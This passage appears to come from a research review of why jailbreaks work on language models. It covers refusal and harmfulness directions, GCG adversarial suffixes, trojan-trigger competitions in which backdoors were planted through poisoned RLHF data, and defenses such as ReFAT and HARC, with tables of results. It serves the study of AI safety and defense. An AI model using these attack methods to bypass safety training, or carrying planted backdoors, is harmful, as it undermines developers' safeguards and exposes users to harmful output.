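The two directions pushed the reply in opposite ways, which is good causal evidence that they do different things. The result is weaker evidence that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. The slides show that adding the refusal direction also produced "No" for a harmful request, so this direction may favour negative replies whether or not the model judges a request harmful. A reader commenting on the team's summary of the work objected that answering "No" differs from refusing to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may act in a shallow way, by prompting the words of a refusal.

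On the two measures, jailbreaks generally suppressed the refusal signal, but some left the harmfulness signal strong. In those cases the model represented the request as harmful and complied anyway, as the idea of competing objectives predicts. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites earlier work that found the same pattern, with models still representing the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. *HARC* (2026) responds to this pattern by training models to link the harmfulness and refusal directions.

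Persuasion prompts seem to belong mostly with these cases. On a Qwen2 model, a classifier based on the model's own harmfulness signal flagged 75% of persuasion prompts, while Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier, flagged only 17.8%. The model therefore detected the harm in most of these prompts. It may have missed the harm in the remaining quarter, or its signal may have been too weak for the classifier to flag them.

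An adversarial suffix is part of the instruction, so measuring harmfulness at the instruction's last token means measuring it at the end of the suffix, not at the end of the request. A low reading there would not mean that the model had failed to register the harm while processing the request itself. A cipher can alter the reading at every token, because the request never appears in plain words. If researchers measured harmfulness throughout each prompt, they might find that suffixes and ciphers cause safety training to fail at different stages, even when both suppress the same refusal direction.

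### More than one way to refuse

Refusal may involve more than one internal mechanism. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradients to search for directions in the model's activations that control refusal. A direction qualified if removing it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it left answers to harmless requests largely unchanged. Removing these directions lowered scores on a truthfulness test about 40% less, on average, than removing the standard refusal direction did. The standard direction therefore seems to carry something besides refusal.

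They then looked for whole regions of such directions. If b₁ to bₙ are directions at right angles to one another, the region is a cone containing every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below 0.

In a two-dimensional cone, b₁, b₂ and the combination 0.6b₁ + 0.8b₂ would all control refusal. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, but more of the sampled directions worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

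A cone can have several dimensions even if the model has only one way to refuse. Two directions at right angles in one layer can still affect each other later, because each layer transforms what it receives. When the researchers removed one direction, activity along the other often fell in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect each other at any layer, and found several that controlled refusal, though each additional one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together steadily increased compliance, and removing four or more had a greater effect than removing the standard direction. This suggests that the directions control partly separate mechanisms.

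A search over activations, like a search over tokens, may find ways to break refusal that the model's normal processing never uses. To test whether a prompt could reach one of their independent directions, Wollschläger and colleagues added a term to GCG that rewarded suffixes for suppressing it. The resulting suffixes suppressed the direction and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction did. So text can reach this direction, but the experiment does not show that ordinary suffixes or hand-written jailbreaks do. The search also kept GCG's usual affirmative target, which may account for some of the successes. The researchers note as a further limitation that they optimized all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had produced using the standard refusal direction.

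If models have several partly independent ways to refuse, two jailbreaks could both prevent a refusal without suppressing the same refusal direction. Researchers who measure only the standard direction could then mistake different jailbreaks for similar ones, or fail to explain a jailbreak that works through another direction.

### Explaining one jailbreak at a time

Kumar and Ahuja respond to this variety by giving up the search for one explanation of all jailbreaks. Their method, LOCA, takes a request that the model refuses and a successful jailbreak of the same request, and looks for the fewest internal changes that make the jailbreak fail. The possible changes come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many directions, most of them inactive at any moment, which people can often interpret. For each token and each direction v, the method estimates the effect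 of moving the jailbreak's activation to its value for the plain request:

estimated effect = (gradient · v) × [(plain activation − jailbreak activation) · v].

The gradient measures how quickly the difference between the model's first-word predictions for the two replies changes as the activation moves. If that difference falls by 0.5 for each unit along v, and the plain request lies 2 units further along, the estimated reduction is 1.0. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction, recalculates and repeats. On a Llama chat model, it restored the refusal after six changes on average, while two older methods usually failed even after 20.

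In early layers, the changes that mattered most for restoring refusal were at the tokens of the user's instruction. In later layers, they were almost all at punctuation and chat template tokens. This supports part of the explanation developed from suffixes, that information about harm moves from the request to the template tokens, and extends it to jailbreaks from a broad benchmark. It does not show that different jailbreaks block this movement in the same way. To test that, researchers would need to compare the changes that restore refusal for a suffix with those for a role-play prompt or a cipher containing the same request.

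LOCA would also miss some jailbreaks, because it judges each change by its effect on the first word of the reply. If a model opens with "Sorry" and then answers anyway, its first word already matches a refusal, so LOCA has almost nothing to correct.

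## Whether the explanations help to find or repair real flaws

An explanation of why suffixes work should also help researchers find and repair flaws. Methods for finding flaws are hard to test on an ordinary chat model, because nobody knows in advance what is wrong with it. Researchers can instead train a flaw into a model on purpose and check whether a search finds it.

### Recovering a planted trigger

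Such a flaw is known as a backdoor or trojan. The model behaves normally until its input contains a secret string, called the trigger, that sets off unwanted behaviour. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which concerns image classifiers, explains that this setup is useful because the organizers know the trigger and can therefore tell whether an explanation has found the true cause. It also warns that real flaws may not resemble planted ones.

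In the Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, the organizers fine-tuned open Pythia language models to continue certain innocent-looking strings, called triggers, with malicious text, such as a damaging computer command. Each model had 100 malicious texts, with ten triggers for each. Contestants received all the malicious texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find triggers for the other 80.

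Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, describe the two scores used in the contest. Both rely on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences two texts share. One score compares what the model writes after a submitted trigger with the malicious text, so it measures whether the trigger works. The other, recall, measures whether it is the right trigger. If Y is the set of planted triggers for one malicious text and X is the set of submitted ones,

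recall = (1/|Y|) Σ max BLEU(x, y),

where the sum runs over every planted trigger y, and the maximum picks out the submitted trigger x most similar to it.

The winning team used GCG and scored 0.987 for effect but 0.167 for recall. Random sentences in the style of the known triggers would have scored 0.14–0.17 for recall through chance overlap. The team's search could therefore make the model write almost any of the malicious texts, but it recovered essentially nothing about the triggers the organizers had planted. GCG with standard settings had scored 0.068 for effect and 0.109 for recall, so the team's search was far better at producing the texts but barely better at finding the true triggers.

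*Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition* (Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar, 2024) helps to explain why GCG can miss planted triggers. The team, which won one of the competition's tracks, tried starting GCG from the planted triggers themselves. In the smaller of the two final models, the search stayed in place for only about a third of the triggers. For the rest, it moved to a different string that made the malicious text even more likely. Such a search would usually move away from the planted trigger even if it found it, so more computing power would not solve the problem.

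The same team found a hint that the triggers had something in common inside the model, though their wording suggested no connection. When the team searched for a trigger for one malicious text, starting from a known trigger for an unrelated text made the search much faster, and sometimes it needed only one to three steps. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) looks back on the contest and questions whether existing methods of reconstructing triggers are suitable for auditing models. It hypothesizes that the gap between effect and recall will grow in larger models.

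### Planted jailbreaks

Each trigger in that contest produced one fixed text. *Competition Report* (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest closer to jailbreaking, in which each planted string switched off refusals for any request. The organizers used reinforcement learning from human feedback to train five copies of Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests. In a quarter of the training data, they added a secret string to the prompt and marked the harmful reply as the better one. For each model, contestants then looked for a suffix of 5 to 15 tokens that made its replies as harmful as possible. A reward model scored the replies, giving lower scores to more harmful ones.

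Twelve teams entered. One contestant, Krystof Mitka, recovered one of the five triggers exactly and another except for its final exclamation mark. On the model where he succeeded exactly, a team called TML found a suffix that shared no token with the planted one and had a stronger effect. Its average score was −7.1, compared with −5.2 for the planted trigger and 3.2 with no suffix. (Rando and colleagues write that no other submission beat a planted trigger, but their detailed results show another team doing so on the same model, with −6.0.)

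The two contestants used different kinds of evidence. TML found its suffix through a gradient-guided search, similar to GCG, for strings that made the model's usual refusal unlikely. Mitka compared the models' weights. All five models had started from the same base model, so the vectors for the tokens in a trigger had changed more in the model trained on that trigger than in the other four. He ranked tokens by this change to get a short list to combine. The organizers also helped by announcing that the triggers contained no spaces and that some were readable English. For the nearly exact recovery, he guessed the phrase to fill in two missing pieces of words.

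Traces that training had left in the weights therefore revealed the true trigger, while a search based on effect found something else. As Rando and colleagues acknowledge, developers can rarely use Mitka's method because they seldom have several copies of a model trained on differently poisoned data.

TML's suffix may still have worked through the planted backdoor, by activating the same internal route as the true trigger. If so, tracing the suffix's effect inside the model could lead to the backdoor, even though the string itself is misleading. Or the suffix may have exploited an ordinary weakness in the model's safety training. Such weaknesses evidently existed, since five random strings lowered one model's average score from 2.8 to −0.5. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by disabling whatever the planted trigger acts on and checking whether TML's suffix still works. None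 of the teams relied solely on tracing mechanisms inside the models.

Merely detecting that a model has a backdoor is easier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports that methods that reconstruct triggers detected backdoors acceptably well in more than half of the research programme's rounds. These methods could struggle when several triggers led to the same behaviour, as in the 2023 challenge. *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some harmless strings look as strong as planted triggers, so a method that catches most triggers also raises many false alarms.

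An ordinary chat model has no planted string, and the cause of a jailbreak would be some gap in its safety training. But experiments with planted strings show that a search can produce a behaviour without revealing its cause. The wording of a suffix is therefore weak evidence about what went wrong in training, even when the suffix works every time.

### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

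Repairing flaws tests the explanations differently from finding them, because repair depends less on the wording of a suffix than on what the suffix does inside the model. *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training* (Yu, Do and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct attempt at repair. It claims that adversarial attacks share one mechanism, which is to remove the refusal direction.

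The study tested four attacks on Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B: GCG suffixes; PAIR, in which another model refines the prompt; the version of AutoDAN that evolves prompts from a hand-written jailbreak; and a set of hand-written templates. On average, successful attacks of all four kinds moved the model's activations away from the refusal direction. This correlation alone does not show that the shift caused the attacks to succeed.

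In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues tested whether the attacks depend on this shift. They left each successful attack in place but reset the activation along the refusal direction to its average for plain harmful requests. Success fell sharply for all four attacks. Arditi and colleagues did not run this experiment in their study of a single suffix, and the result is good evidence that the attacks depend on weak activation along the refusal direction. But activation along this direction can itself cause refusals, so restoring it might bring them back even if an attack had worked in some other way. Scores on two tests of general ability barely changed, which counts against this explanation, but neither test focuses on harmless requests that sound harmful.

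If attacks work by removing the refusal direction, a model should be safer if it can refuse without it. Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, trains for this. Half the time, it removes the direction while the model processes a harmful request, and still trains the model to refuse. With each term averaged over the training examples, the loss is

L = −½ log p(refusal | harmful request, direction removed) − ½ log p(refusal | harmful request) − log p(answer | harmless request).

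Training changes the refusal direction, so ReFAT recalculates it every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. ReFAT removes this direction only during training.

Yu and colleagues compared ReFAT with ordinary refusal training on the same data and with three kinds of adversarial training. R2D2, introduced in 2024 with the HarmBench test set, trains on harmful requests with GCG suffixes and keeps updating the suffixes as the model changes. Continuous adversarial training (CAT) replaces the suffixes with small adversarial changes to the token vectors, and latent adversarial training (LAT) makes such changes in the residual stream. Both find the changes with gradients and do not use the refusal direction.

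The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over three judges. "Direction removed" is an attack that ablates the refusal direction inside the model. The last column gives the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Hand-written | Direction removed | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, original | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 | 97.2 |
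| Refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 | 96.4 |
| R2D2 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 1.3 | 6.3 | 43.9 | 90.2 |
| CAT | 11.8 | 16.1 | 0.8 | 8.0 | 36.5 | 96.6 |
| LAT | 9.1 | 20.7 | 0.1 | 6.3 | 45.0 | 98.0 |
| ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 97.6 |
| Mistral, original | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 | 92.4 |
| Refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 | 88.4 |
| R2D2 | 22.7 | 39.5 | 27.4 | 19.2 | 44.6 | 80.0 |
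| CAT | 19.9 | 45.7 | 32.4 | 10.1 | 67.2 | 83.6 |
| ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 | 88.4 |
| Gemma, original | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 | 89.2 |
| Refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 | 88.4 |
| CAT | 14.9 | 14.8 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 64.4 | 87.9 |
| ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 | 88.7 |

ReFAT cut the success rate of suffixes by half on Llama and by about three-quarters or more on the other two models, and caused little over-refusal. Its training data included 150 requests of the same kind as those in the last column, so over-refusal might be higher on less familiar requests. Ordinary refusal training barely affected GCG's success rate, so removing the direction during training substantially strengthened the defense.

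But CAT and LAT did about as well against suffixes on Llama, and CAT came close on the other two models. A developer could therefore have achieved much the same protection against suffixes without knowing about the refusal direction. ReFAT has clearer advantages against PAIR, which succeeded least often against it on all three models, and in computation. It needs 1.5 forward passes through the model for every one in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 11 for CAT and LAT and 2,566 for R2D2.

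The Gemma model trained with CAT resisted most suffixes, but removing its refusal direction still bypassed its refusals 64.4% of the time. The model still depended heavily on that one direction, but suffixes had presumably become worse at suppressing it. So dependence on a single direction may matter less than how easily text can suppress that direction.

Some suffixes still worked after ReFAT. In examples from Llama-3, they made the model reply in Italian or slang. Yu and colleagues suspect that the harmless instructions they used to calculate the direction were too uniform, and suggest using more varied ones. Testing this change would be useful because it should help if their explanation is right, and would not obviously help if it is wrong.

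### Whether training on suffixes protects against other attacks

If suffixes exploit a general flaw, training a model to resist them should also protect it from attacks not used in training. R2D2 is the natural test because it trains the model directly on suffixes. The best comparison is ordinary refusal training on the same data without suffixes.

On Mistral, R2D2 lowered GCG's success rate by 35 percentage points more than refusal training did, and AutoDAN's by 23 points more. But the extra reduction for PAIR was only 4 points, and hand-written jailbreaks worked slightly more often after R2D2 than after refusal training. On Llama, the extra reduction was larger for PAIR (10 points) than for GCG (6 points). Resistance therefore extended beyond suffix attacks, but the gains varied by attack, and the pattern differed between the two models.

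The suffixes may not account for all of R2D2's benefit, because R2D2 also trains the model away from harmful answers, which ordinary refusal training does not do. R2D2 also reduced the share of harmless requests answered, which was 6 percentage points lower than after refusal training on Llama and 8 points lower on Mistral. Yu and colleagues used R2D2's default settings, and better settings might have improved this trade-off.

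### Linking recognition of harm to refusal

ReFAT assumes that attacks weaken refusal. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) start instead from the finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal as separate directions. They measured both in successful jailbreaks. A prompt that gave the model an unrestricted persona suppressed the refusal direction but left the harmfulness direction active. PAIR suppressed harmfulness but left refusal active, and requests disguised as code suppressed both. However, the harmfulness direction usually became active again while the models wrote harmful replies.

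HARC therefore trains a model to activate both directions whenever a request is harmful. Let h be the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let f be the similarity between the activation at a chat template token and the refusal direction. For a harmful prompt, the loss is

max(0, 0.5 − h) + max(0, 0.5 − f),

and for a harmless one it is max(0, h) + max(0, f). If a persona prompt has h = 0.6 and f = 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training strengthens refusal. A similar loss applies to the first 32 tokens of the reply. Other terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

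Chua and colleagues tested four attacks: PAIR, persuasion, nested stories and requests disguised as code. The average harm score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.632 to 0.133 on Qwen2.5-7B. They call these scores attack success rates, but their appendix defines them as a judge's average rating from 1 to 5, rescaled from 0 to 1, so they do not measure the share of attacks that succeeded.

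Not all of the drop comes from linking the two directions. The researchers also trained versions with only some parts of the loss and tested them on three of the four attacks.

| Training | Llama: harm score | Llama: harmless refused | Qwen: harm score | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.492 | 10.9% | 0.631 | 9.1% |
| Refusals only | 0.180 | 23.9% | 0.312 | 33.9% |
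| Refusals, staying close to original | 0.233 | 6.5% | 0.400 | 9.6% |
| Plus both directions in the prompt | 0.120 | 3.9% | 0.147 | 5.7% |
| Plus both directions in the reply | 0.113 | 7.8% | 0.217 | 10.4% |
| Full HARC | 0.120 | 3.5% | 0.173 | 2.6% |

Terms that do not involve the directions produced about 70% of the total drop in harm on Llama and about half on Qwen. The directions produced the rest and also reduced over-refusal. Another method in the same study, RepBend, lowered Qwen's harm score to 0.019 on the four attacks, but the model then refused every harmless request in the test.

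HARC kept over-refusal low on smaller models, but less so on larger ones. On a second set of harmless requests, refusals rose from 2.0% to 7.4% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 2.7% to 14.8% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen, although harm scores fell sharply on both. Someone with access to the weights can also easily undo the repair on Llama-3.1-8B by fine-tuning the model on about 160 harmful examples.

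Chua and colleagues did not test GCG suffixes, and they took their jailbreak prompts from existing collections. An old prompt may fail on a retrained model simply because the model has changed, even if a new search would find another that works. This could explain why their results differ so much from those of Yu and colleagues, who apparently ran the PAIR attack afresh on each model. Both studies drew harmful training requests from the same source, but refusal training alone cut PAIR's score on Llama from 0.470 to 0.047 in Chua and colleagues' tests and hardly affected PAIR in Yu and colleagues' tests.

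### When a repair supports an explanation

An explanation can help repair a flaw even if it is wrong. Yu and colleagues found that PAIR moves activations away from the refusal direction, while Chua and colleagues found that it suppresses harmfulness and leaves refusal active. This disagreement may be partly about terminology, because Yu and colleagues measured their refusal direction at the end of the user's turn, close to where Chua and colleagues measured harmfulness. Both repairs reduced PAIR's success, so we cannot use that result to determine which account is right.

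None of the repairs shows that stopping suffixes required an explanation of why they work. R2D2, CAT and LAT all reduced GCG's success without one. The refusal direction suggested another form of adversarial training, ReFAT, which takes less compute and also did better against PAIR. Only ReFAT gave strong protection against removal of the refusal direction, but it trains on that removal, so this success does not show that suffixes rely on the same change.

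Suffixes also contributed less to these repairs than one might expect, because researchers could have found the refusal and harmfulness directions without them. However, experiments with suffixes helped persuade Yu and colleagues that the refusal direction was worth targeting.

ReFAT might work simply because it removes a signal the model relies on, which forces the model to learn other ways to refuse. That could make the model harder to jailbreak even if suffixes mainly worked by adding a signal to comply. Researchers could test this by training other copies of the model while removing a different direction, chosen so that its removal disrupts replies about as much as removing the refusal direction does. If those copies resisted new suffixes equally well, ReFAT's success would be little evidence about how suffixes work. If only removing the refusal direction helped, the repair would be evidence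 for the explanation behind it.
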